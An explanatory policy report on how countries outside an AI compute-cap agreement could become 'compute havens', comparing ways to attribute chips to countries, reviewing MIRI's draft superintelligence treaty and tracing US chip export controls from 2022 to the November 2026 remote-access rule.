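# Compute havens: how AI compute caps could be escaped through countries outside the agreement

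## What a compute cap is and how a country outside it becomes a haven

A compute cap is an agreed limit on computing power for artificial intelligence. It can apply to a single training run, to the chips a developer holds in one cluster, or to a country's total computing power. A compute haven is a jurisdiction outside such an agreement, or lax within it, where a developer can do the capped work without anyone counting or punishing it. The term is modeled on "tax haven", and the worry is similar, since a limit that holds in most countries may only push the work into the others. Economists use the term "leakage" for the part of an activity that moves elsewhere instead of stopping.

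No international compute cap is in force as of December 2026. There are draft treaties, a few national rules that use compute thresholds for other purposes, and some policy research. Most of the evidence on how a haven would work has to come from related fields, especially American chip export controls and older agreements on tax, shipping and the ozone layer.

### Why compute is the thing to limit

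Developers train a modern AI model by running a program that works through a large body of data and adjusts billions of numbers inside the model. Every adjustment takes arithmetic, which is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), and the total number of FLOP gives the size of a training run. "Compute" means the processing power and, loosely, the chips that supply it.

Compute is one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that it is the only one of the three that a government can easily control. Anyone with a dataset or a piece of code can share a copy for almost nothing, but chips are physical objects that a seller can refuse to ship to a given buyer. A large training run needs thousands of them in a data centre that draws a great deal of power, so an outsider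 can detect it. Chips and the hours they run can also be counted. Only a few firms design the chips, build the machines that print them, or run the factories that make them.

Compute caps matter because a model's abilities depend partly on compute. General performance has improved predictably with more compute, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites growth in the training compute of leading systems by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. But Sastry and colleagues themselves list better algorithms, better hardware and small specialised models with dangerous abilities among the limits of the approach. A fixed cap therefore allows more capable models as methods improve, even if everyone obeys it.

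### A run, a cluster or a national total

The size of a training run is the number of chips, times the operations each chip performs per second, times the running time in seconds. If an Nvidia H100, the usual yardstick, sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second during training (around 40 per cent of its peak), then 5,000 of them reach 10^25 FLOP in about 58 days, and 100,000 reach it in under three days. A cap on the size of the run treats these two cases alike, while a cap on the size of the cluster, for example 20,000 chips, blocks only the second.

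Existing law has used both measures, but only to trigger duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer must then assess and mitigate risks and report serious incidents. US Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023 and revoked in January 2025, required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations and clusters above 10^20 operations per second with fast networking between the chips. Neither limited the size of training runs, and both relied on figures that companies reported themselves, as Ansari points out.

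Sastry and colleagues use "cluster" for any amount of compute that works as a single system, even when its parts are far apart, but an inspector who goes from building to building will use a narrower meaning. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run that uses 100,000 H100s spread across 20 data centres, with 5,000 in each. Most large runs still take place in one or a few data centres, but advances in distributed training, which shares one run between distant sites, make it easier to split a run this way. A cap on the size of each data centre would miss such a run, even if it were large enough to break a cap on total FLOP.

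A cap on a country's total computing power is the least selective option. It covers all the AI chips attributed to the country, usually measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. A country cannot evade it by dividing chips between buildings within its borders. But the cap also covers chips that only run models for customers and are not used for training, and it cannot work until the parties agree which chips count toward which country's total.

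### Why some countries would stay outside

According to Ansari in April 2026, international compute proposals are still at the conceptual or early negotiating stage. One draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require each party to ban training above set thresholds. The commitments governments have signed are much milder, and only some governments have signed them.

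The latest example is the Paris Call of 9 November 2026 (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026). Its signers promise common methods for evaluating advanced models and shared warnings about serious incidents, and the companies also promise mechanisms to shut a model down. The call contains no limit on compute. The first official list had six states and ten companies (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026), and others could still sign. A list published a day later had nine companies and nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026), although the American treasury secretary took part in the talks.

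The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a broader appeal published in September, was signed by leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. It asks United Nations members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. The United States and China did not sign it either. Of the two lists, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan are only on this one, and France and Japan are only on the Paris list of 10 November.

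Universal membership from the start seems unlikely, because a cap would burden its members more than these declarations do. Declarations are weak evidence about treaties, though, since a state might dismiss a symbolic text and still join a cap that its main rival had also accepted.

A compute cap's reach depends on which countries stay out. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, put the American share of the world's AI compute at almost three-quarters as of May 2025, so a cap without the United States would miss most of what it was meant to limit. A haven is instead a smaller country that stays out when the big holders of compute have joined. It may have little compute of its own, but it can offer a site, a power supply and a legal system in which the cap does not apply.

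### What a treaty can ask of a country that has not joined

Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a country outside it without that country's consent. Article 35 requires the country to accept any obligation expressly and in writing. The scholarly commentary *Article 34 General rule regarding third States* traces the rule to the sovereignty and independence of states, and adds that it is not absolute. Under the main exception, in Article 38, a treaty rule can come to bind outsiders if it becomes customary law. Customary law forms when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it, and no state yet limits its compute for that reason.

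A non-party that hosts a giant cluster breaks no promise, so this is a different problem from cheating. Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires parties to perform a treaty in good faith, and Article 60 allows them to suspend or end it if another party commits a material breach. They have no such remedy against a country that never joined. A party that deliberately avoids checking its own data centres is closer to a cheat than to an outsider, even if the effect on the amount of training is the same.

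A treaty between states binds companies only through the laws that their governments pass. If a developer leaves a member country and builds its next cluster in a non-party, every government involved may still have kept its commitments. The developer may also have ordinary commercial reasons to move. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, says that cloud companies go where power is cheap, obstacles to building are few and the financial incentives are good. A country that wants the investment can offer all of this without mentioning the cap.

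Inspections and penalties are the natural response to a member state that cheats, but they don't reach a company that has moved outside the agreement unless the members' laws still apply to it there. Under Article 29 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty binds each party for its entire territory unless the parties intend otherwise, so territory is the obvious starting point for a cap. The parties could also agree to count what their companies do elsewhere.

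### Four ways to charge compute to a country

The attribution basis is the rule that decides which country a given amount of compute counts towards. For example, a cluster of 50,000 H100-equivalents might be located in country A. The chips belong to a local subsidiary whose ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership, is based in country B. A specialist firm from country C runs the data centre, and an AI developer from country D rents the whole cluster to train a model.

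| Basis | Which country's account | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Where the chips stand | A |
| Owner | Where the ultimate parent of the chips' owner has its seat | B |
| Operator | Where the company running the data centre has its seat | C |
| User | Where the customer whose work runs on the chips has its seat | D |

If B, C and D have joined the agreement and A has not, a host basis counts none of the 50,000 chips toward any member's total, while each of the other bases counts all of them. If only D is outside, only the user basis misses the cluster, even though the chips are in a member country. When members use different bases, they can miss chips that any single basis would count. Suppose all four countries are members, but A counts by owner and B counts by host. A attributes the chips to B, B attributes them to A, and they count toward no country's total unless C or D counts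 them.

Arrangements of this kind are already fairly common. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues) reviews 775 data centres outside the United States to see how far governments could regulate AI through the companies that operate them. That question arises only because a data centre's operator can belong to a different country from its host. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) focuses more on the legal entities that own and operate data centres than on where the buildings stand. It also describes how the laws of the two countries can conflict. The United States passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 after struggling to obtain data that American providers kept in foreign data centres, and a provider in that position can face contradictory demands from its home and host governments.

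The user basis is the least tied to the physical chips. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, pointed out that Chinese organisations could rent through the cloud the same chips that American export controls barred them from buying. The four bases also require different evidence. Applying the host basis means finding a building, and applying the owner basis means tracing shareholdings through several company registers. A contract or licence normally names the operator, but only the company that bills the user may know who the user is.

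### Three routes out

The simplest way to try to escape a compute cap is to build the cluster in a country outside the agreement. Nobody needs to hide the cluster, because that country's government hasn't agreed to any cap. Whether the work escapes the cap depends on whether members count compute only by the country where the cluster is located.

A second route is to hide who owns the chips. A developer from a member country sets up a chain of shell companies, which have little more than a registration, so that the chips seem to belong to someone in a country outside the agreement or to no identifiable owner. The register does not list the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately controls or profits from the company.

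The third is to split control across countries, as in the example of A, B, C and D. Every company may be exactly what it says it is, but the arrangement evades the cap by letting each government argue that the cluster should be counted under another country.

An evader could split control of a training run as well as the work itself. Heim and colleagues compared dividing one run among several compute providers to "structuring" in finance, where a launderer breaks a large sum into deposits too small to report. They thought a well-placed threshold would make this hard. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times the compute of the last, so if the threshold sits just above present models, an evader needs more than ten providers, each with a very large cluster to rent, and few such providers exist. This argument assumes that the threshold keeps up with the frontier. It also assumes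 that the evader has to rent compute, which an evader who owns 20 medium-sized data centres does not.

### Where the worry came from

The fear of compute havens dates from a handful of policy papers published in 2023 and 2024, before any serious negotiation over a cap. These papers were mostly about oversight, including who should report large training runs and to whom. In October 2023, Egan and Heim proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their largest customers, as banks do. They advised against a blanket ban on Chinese access to the American cloud, partly because China would then build its own capacity or find access elsewhere. They thought the scheme would need consistent international standards to last. In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues named "compute caps" as one possible enforcement tool, which would be built into hardware by limiting the connections between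 chips. They listed the incentive to evade among the risks of the whole approach.

A month later, Heim and colleagues gave the fullest account of this risk. They warned that if one country regulated alone, even one with as large a share of the cloud market as the United States, compute providers and their customers might move to places with lighter rules. They called this "regulatory flight across borders". The regulating country would lose business and visibility into what developers were doing, and the riskiest projects would have the most reason to leave. Large providers already had data centres in many countries, and customers could use them from anywhere. Some governments might also try to attract the business, much as Ireland had attracted multinational companies with low corporate taxes.

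They also suggested a remedy, a "club" in which only countries that accept the oversight rules can buy advanced chips. This relies on the fact that a compute haven needs tens of thousands of chips that it cannot make itself, whereas a tax haven needs little more than a company register and some bankers. As the paper states, the club works only as long as the United States and its allies control chip manufacturing.

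In 2024, nobody had measured how many firms would move, and Heim and colleagues called for research on this question, the elasticity of the compute market. The case for worrying rested on analogy with tax and money laundering, and it concerned reporting rules rather than caps. A firm has a much stronger reason to move to escape a cap, because it could then train a model that its competitors at home are forbidden to train, whereas escaping a reporting rule only spares it some paperwork and scrutiny.

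## How draft compute treaties deal with countries that do not join

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group which argues that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, published a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty is built around the idea of a chip buyers' club, which Heim and colleagues suggested in 2024. Its fifteen articles would create a coalition, led by the United States and China, to halt the most dangerous AI development. MIRI offers the text as an example and concedes that the political will for it does not exist. The treaty is still the most developed draft of a compute cap, and much of it concerns countries that do not join.

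Countries that refuse to join matter more to a compute treaty than to most treaties. If a single reckless project could kill everyone, as MIRI believes, an agreement that covers nearly every country can still fail completely. A separate MIRI post on non-parties also lists some lesser harms. Member countries could secretly move research to an unmonitored country, and researchers could emigrate to one. Firms there could undercut competitors that pay for compliance, and those competitors would then lobby their own governments against joining.

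### The thresholds and whom they bind

The draft caps individual training runs and puts clusters under inspection. It sets no national total.

| What a developer has or does | Rule for members |
|---|---|
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training run from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval beforehand from American and Chinese inspectors, then monitoring |
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
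| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power, or more than 1,280 GB of memory | Allowed only in a declared facility, under monitoring |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, which is more than hobbyists spend but about what a well-funded university lab has. By the draft's figures, which assume fast low-precision arithmetic, 16 H100s would take two years to reach the banned level, and 1,000 would take about twelve days. A haven for this cap could therefore be small, and according to the commentary, a search might not find a site with 1,000 chips.

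The draft sets no national total, so the attribution basis determines which government has to register a cluster, admit inspectors and stop a forbidden run. Articles IV and V give those duties to each member for everything "within its jurisdiction", a phrase the draft never defines. Article I refers to "borders and jurisdictions", so jurisdiction presumably extends beyond territory. But a government can only give inspectors access to buildings in its own territory, so for registration and inspection the draft works on a host basis.

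The original definition of a cluster counted only computing power, and the memory limit was added later. Chips formed one cluster if they were in the same place, had connections faster than 25 gigabits per second, or worked together over a network. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) pointed out that the agreement's existing ban on training above the limits across many small sites was hard to enforce, because each site could fall below the registration limit. The added limit of 1,280 GB, the memory of 16 H100s, brings more of these sites into the register. MIRI estimates that it nearly doubles the cost of a hidden network and forces the operator to use five times as many sites, each of which technicians would have to visit. The estimate is rough because it comes from a simulation that extrapolates published experiments to scales nobody has tried.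 The new definition also binds only members, so the coalition has to rely on keeping chips out of countries that have not joined.

### Denying chips to outsiders

Under Article VI, inspectors follow every new AI chip from the factory to a declared facility. Sales between members have a presumption of approval, and sales to non-party states, or to "entities outside a Party State", have a presumption of denial. Chipmaking equipment gets no presumption of approval even between members, because a country could join, build a chip industry and then leave. Non-members would also need the members' permission to buy other chips made with a 28-nanometre or finer process. This requirement would cover the processors in ordinary phones and laptops, making it a much heavier penalty than a ban on AI chips alone.

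This is also a host basis, because the rule depends on where the chips go. A company from a non-party can buy chips for a data centre in a member country, but a member's company cannot buy them for a data centre in a non-party. Hiding the owner behind shell companies gains little, because the chips end up in a monitored building whoever owns them. Article I says that only parties may "own or operate" the relevant chips, which suggests an owner or operator basis, but no later article sets up a way to trace owners.

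According to the commentary, denial is feasible because the supply chain depends on so few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the machines that print them. MIRI adds that if China, the United States and their close allies all joined, an outside country would find it virtually impossible to make state-of-the-art AI hardware.

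Taiwan is an awkward case because it makes the chips but could hardly sign as a state alongside China. The draft follows a useful precedent from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

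Export denial does not affect chips that a non-party already has. MIRI expects this stock to shrink as chips wear out and become obsolete. Chips would still wear out, but they become obsolete because newer chips are better, and Article VIII bans the design of more efficient ones. If that ban worked, old chips in a haven would stay useful for longer than they do today.

### What outsiders could still rent

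Article V gives members 120 days to find all clusters above the limit and gather them in declared facilities. An appendix more realistically allows two years for the smallest clusters. Owners keep their chips. Large data centres stay where they are and are monitored, while small clusters move to larger facilities and their owners use them remotely. Article VII provides for on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared work to check the declarations. If inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing, the operator must switch them off.

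Foreign customers may still rent these chips. The monitoring applies to whatever runs in the building, so a developer from a country outside the treaty is subject to the same 10^24 limit as a local one, and nobody needs to check the customer's nationality. If every country that hosts a large cluster were a member, rules based on where the chips are located would be enough by themselves.

The commentary mentions a tougher option: barring non-parties from renting members' chips or even from using AI models over the internet. The rules would then depend partly on who the user is, which would require finding out who each customer really is. This would make membership more valuable, but it would also give outsiders a stronger reason to build their own clusters. Egan and Heim had the same worry about cutting China off from the American cloud.

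### Duties that follow people and firms

Article VIII restricts research as well as training. It covers research into better training methods, ways to train outside monitored facilities, and better AI chips. Members must not assist prohibited research, including by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing or supplying chips.

The commentary illustrates this with a company in one country that hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third. This is split control, similar to the four-country example in the previous section. The draft requires each of the three governments to forbid its own part of the arrangement, so none of them can claim that the work is another's responsibility. If the country with the chips is a non-party, the other two must still forbid their parts.

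MIRI says these duties "travel with people and organizations". A researcher who moved to a non-party to do banned work would still risk arrest by member countries. The duties bind people by nationality and firms on something close to the user or owner basis. MIRI thinks this is feasible because few people are involved. The top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff by the draft's estimate, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. The coalition would also pay for former AI developers to move into safer research, as a centre founded in 1994 did for Soviet weapons scientists.

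The article covers less than the post suggests. It obliges a member to prevent banned research "by any entity within its jurisdiction", and national laws differ on whether that includes an emigrant or a foreign subsidiary. It also applies only to research. A company that runs a well-known method on more chips in a non-party country is arguably doing no prohibited research. Only Article IV's cap on training would then restrict it, and that cap is also limited to a member's jurisdiction, which the draft does not define. The draft needs a sentence applying the cap to members' companies, and the subsidiaries they control, wherever they train.

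### Rewards and import bans

Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses, and richer members would give poorer ones technical help and pay part of their costs. All members could also own and make AI chips under supervision, which outsiders mostly could not do. Access to the shared clusters depends on where the customer comes from, so it assumes a user basis. This access looks like a weak reward as long as outsiders can rent the same chips commercially.

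A country that joined under the November 2025 text would have little say. The council starts with only the United States and China, and the two can amend the agreement for everyone by consensus. An earlier version, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, had a council of fifteen members, ten of them elected, and a conference in which each member country had one vote. On the other hand, the council's members now pay the regular budget, which all member countries shared in the earlier version.

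MIRI also proposes that members refuse AI services developed in non-party countries, mainly so that firms there cannot undercut the ones that comply. The fifteen articles contain no such ban, only a general mention of trade restrictions. The wording also leaves open whether a service counts as foreign because of where the chips are or where the developer is based. If the developer's location decides, the ban would not cover a model that a member's company trains in a haven, which is the case the ban is needed for.

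### Protective actions

If chips get through anyway, Article XII lets any member act on credible evidence that a state or company, inside or outside the agreement, is working towards superintelligence. Except in emergencies, the first steps are trade and asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that the draft allows cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres, as a last resort. The state that acts must publish its purpose and its conditions for stopping, and it may not take territory or change a government. Strikes can only target the country where the data centre is, whereas asset freezes and visa bans can reach owners and staff who live elsewhere.

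A treaty cannot take away the rights of a country that never signed it, so the draft's article relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and lawyers dispute how far it permits force before one happens. Applying it to a training run would require a very broad reading of it. The members can only promise one another not to treat a strike as aggression, which they do in the draft.

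The procedure is oddly stricter about inspections than about protective actions. A short-notice inspection needs the agreement of both the United States and China, but a protective action needs no prior approval, only a review by the council afterwards. Only members have to admit inspectors, so the coalition would depend on intelligence work to monitor non-members. Article X encourages members to share intelligence but does not require it.

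Article XV is meant to stop a member from becoming a haven. A country that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and, in that time, hand over its large clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. It can still face protective actions after it leaves. According to the commentary, this goes beyond the withdrawal clauses of earlier treaties. A government determined to leave with its chips would presumably ignore these requirements, and the other members would have to rely on Article XII again.

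### The 2023 draft

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed the same ceiling of 10^24 FLOP two years before MIRI, with regulation starting at 10^21 FLOP. It is otherwise much less detailed than MIRI's text. Members would report their own large concentrations of hardware, promise to negotiate over an inspection agency, and report suspected dangerous projects to the Security Council. The treaty has no trade measures against non-parties and no controls on chip exports. It would enter into force after only two ratifications, so nearly every country could still be outside it when it took effect.

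However, one of Miotti's provisions is stronger than anything in the MIRI draft. It bans the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above the ceiling. A model trained in a haven would therefore be illegal to use in any member country, and nobody would have to show who trained it or where. But the ban would also outlaw models already in use. MIRI counts between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025, many of them free to download, and regards a ban on using them as unworkable. Its own draft forbids only large further training of these models.

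### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that the draft coerces countries that have not joined. MIRI replies that states already act against threats of this kind, and that written rules make the deterrent clearer and abuse less likely. Abecassis, a co-author of the draft, presents the agreement as a defensive military coalition of former rivals who face a common threat. Outsiders will see it as defensive only if they accept that the threat is real, and the draft sets a very low threshold for treating training as a threat. Under Article II, unauthorised training above the limits is presumed to aim at superintelligence. This presumption would cover a non-party that repeated the DeepSeek-V3 training run, even though the original run caused nothing close to the harm feared from superintelligence. Protective actions would still have to be proportionate, but that will not reassure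 a government that doubts the danger. MIRI's commentary also concedes that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme, so not all the precedents support its argument.

The plan also depends on both the United States and China joining. According to the draft, an American pause alone might gain six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a joint pause without global enforcement might gain perhaps a couple of years. MIRI argues that the two countries together could bring in almost everyone else, because most countries with many advanced chips depend on trade with one or both of them. That seems right, but it does not help if either refuses. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a critique of a related plan from the advocacy group ControlAI, argues that such a treaty would probably struggle in China because it misjudges how a one-party state works. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft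 responds to doubts about political will by saying that it is often missing until it suddenly appears, for example after a near miss. The draft also sets out stages that start with a joint declaration and exchanges of information.

Another proposal, by eva b, is designed to start without the superpowers. Middle powers would press other countries to join through export controls on AI hardware and software and import restrictions on AI services from non-members. The agreement is meant to work alongside a verification scheme like MIRI's. However, a coalition without the United States would have less to withhold, since American companies design most of the chips.

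MIRI accepts that monitoring non-parties is a burden on members, who have to check even the harmless ones, and that this may make small countries hesitate to join. It expects the founders to pay most of the cost in the early years, when there are the most non-parties to monitor. Neither the draft nor the post estimates that cost.

Better algorithms are a harder problem. The draft cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 16 H100s could do in four years what about 1,300 do now, and the monitoring threshold would have to fall just as fast to cover the same abilities. MIRI proposes banning the research that causes the decline. The coalition's technical body could also lower the thresholds immediately for thirty days, but keeping them lower after that would require the council's agreement.

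Both remedies apply only inside member countries, unless the duties on people and firms work as MIRI hopes. MIRI grants that research in non-parties could in the extreme cancel the coalition's advantage in compute, but thinks this would take a country with few chips many years. That may be too optimistic, because progress can come in jumps. MIRI itself credits one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, with about two years' worth of gains. Researchers in a non-party could also use AI models to help them. In its draft, MIRI judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously good enough at AI research for this to matter much, and warned that better ones would require controls on running models as well as on training them. Models have improved a great deal since then, and an outsider who rents chips in a member country to run one for research would not break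 any of the training limits.

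## US chip rules from 2022 to 2026: from where the chip stands to who uses it

The United States has spent four years trying to keep advanced AI chips away from Chinese developers, and it has run into most of the problems that havens would pose for a compute cap. It has had to decide whether to restrict chips based on where they are, which company owns them or which company's work runs on them. It started with location in 2022, added ownership in 2023 and added use in November 2026.

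An export control is a licence requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, decides which items need a licence for which destinations, buyers and uses. The requirement stays with the item after the first sale, so a Malaysian company may need an American licence to send an American chip on to another country (a re-export) or to hand it to another company inside Malaysia (a transfer). The rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology.

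### From the destination to the headquarters

The October 2022 controls used a host basis. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) explained that they applied only to items exported to China and other highly controlled countries. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could still buy the restricted chips for a data centre there.

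A year later the bureau closed that loophole by basing the licence requirement on who owned the buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect that November, required a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5, even if the buyer was a subsidiary located elsewhere. Group D:5 is the American list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China.

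But the new test applied to the company that acquired the chips. If a Malaysian company bought them and rented them to a Chinese developer, neither that test nor the one based on location covered the arrangement, because no Chinese company owned the chips and they were not in China.

### National allocations that nobody enforced

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). No other government measure has come as close to a set of national compute caps. The rule set no limits for the United States and 18 close allies, continued to shut out countries under arms embargoes, and gave every other country an allocation. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave these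 allocations as numbers of advanced chips.

| Buyer outside the 18 allies and the embargoed countries | Limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone placing a small order | About 1,700 chips, not counted towards the country's limit | None |
| Ordinary buyers, taken together | 50,000 chips per country, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement with the United States | Host |
| Approved company with its headquarters in one of these countries | 320,000 chips over two years | Owner |
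| Approved company with its headquarters in the United States or a close ally | Up to 7 per cent of its worldwide AI compute in any one country | Owner |

The legal limits were set in total processing performance (TPP) because chips differ so much in power. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the ceiling for small orders was 26.9 million TPP. Dividing that by 15,832 gives the 1,700 chips.

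The limit of 50,000 chips fell short of a national cap on a host basis because it counted only new sales and left out the chips of companies that Washington had approved. A country could reach its limit and still host several hundred thousand more chips that belonged to American cloud firms. A treaty that capped national totals would have to count all the chips in a country, or its members would invite the exempt companies in.

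The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, days before companies had to start complying. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* lists its reasons as the burden on industry, the harm to American innovation and the diplomatic friction with partners relegated to "second-tier" status, which included Poland, Switzerland and Singapore. Because companies never had to comply, there is no evidence on whether country allocations would have held, only on how governments react to limits set by another government. Parties to a treaty would negotiate their own limits, though probably with much of the same resentment.

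Dropping the rule also put the 2023 ownership test in doubt, because companies could not tell which older provisions had survived. Only on 31 May 2026 did the bureau issue guidance confirming that the license requirement still applied to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, wherever they were (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

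### Renting in third countries

Renting chips remotely was legal because it did not count as an export. The bureau concluded in January 2009 that its rules did not cover providing computing power over a network, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A customer who logs in to a distant machine receives no chip, so no chip is exported. The main qualification came in May 2025, when the bureau warned that a supplier might need a licence if it knew that a Chinese customer would train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

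The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia that March with suitcases full of hard drives holding training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. At the usual eight chips per server, that is around 2,400 chips. In November 2025 the Journal reported that a Shanghai company had access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Indonesia, which an Indonesian telecoms company had bought. The same month, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, were training models in Southeast Asia.

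These cases show that the route worked, but not how much Chinese training went through it. The growth of the host countries' data centres is a poor guide, since other customers use them too. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Malaysia has attracted nearly US$100 billion in investment as a data centre hub since 2021. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, quotes a Shanghai-based former manager of a Malaysian project, who said that operators may have signed large electricity contracts with half the capacity reserved for Chinese clients. This is one anonymous account, and the manager said that operators also signed such contracts to lock in power prices.

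Meanwhile, the US loosened the original host-based restriction. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved some sales to customers in China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, on certain conditions. The change covered chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, such as Nvidia's H200. For most of 2026, a Chinese company could install H200s at home only if the US licensed the sale, but it could rent better chips in Malaysia without a licence.

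### The rule in force since 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds a control based on who uses the chips. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any foreign country if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power, defined as more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, to a company whose headquarters, or ultimate parent's headquarters, is in Macau or a D:5 country. The bureau reviews applications case by case. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" because an executive order replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with it in federal usage, but it covers ordinary AI chips, whether they are used to train models or to run them.

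Indirect access counts, so a Chinese company cannot escape the requirement by renting through a reseller. Suppliers and data centres must investigate their customers, including whether persons in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control them. The provisions on sites and later use are just as relevant to a compute cap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers" added together. Sites are linked if their operators network them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This is the broad meaning of "cluster" that Sastry and colleagues use, and it avoids the weakness of a cap applied to each building separately.

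The requirement also applies when the use of a chip changes. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later provides more than the threshold to Chinese customers, the owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer then needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original sale. Data centres that served such customers before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they may face "future export restrictions".

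Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products a shop or the posts a social media service shows each person, are exempt. The bureau considers them less of a threat to national security.

A separate part of the rule deals with smuggling. Any advanced chip bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence, because the bureau sees a higher than normal risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The requirements therefore depend on both the host country and the owner. In Johor, the centre of Malaysia's boom, a Malaysian-owned data centre needs a licence for chips that an American-owned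 one can import by filing the reports.

The rule also makes it harder for a Chinese chip designer to build its own supply of chips using factories in third countries. Chip factories and packaging companies must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. The new rule leaves them fewer ways to show it if the chip's designer is in a country that faces a licence requirement, such as China.

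Finally, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, threatens governments as well as companies. The department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the export control system. It may also blacklist the foreign persons involved or temporarily cut off exports to them. The MIRI draft lets coalition members impose similar trade restrictions. The American measures are more specific about the chip supply and also apply to countries that have made no commitments.

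### What fits under the threshold

Dividing 12,000,000 by an H100's TPP of 15,832 gives about 758 chips. For Nvidia's newer and more powerful B200, the number is around 330. The Malaysian case of 2025 would have been about three times the threshold if the servers held H100s, and the Indonesian case would have exceeded it by more.

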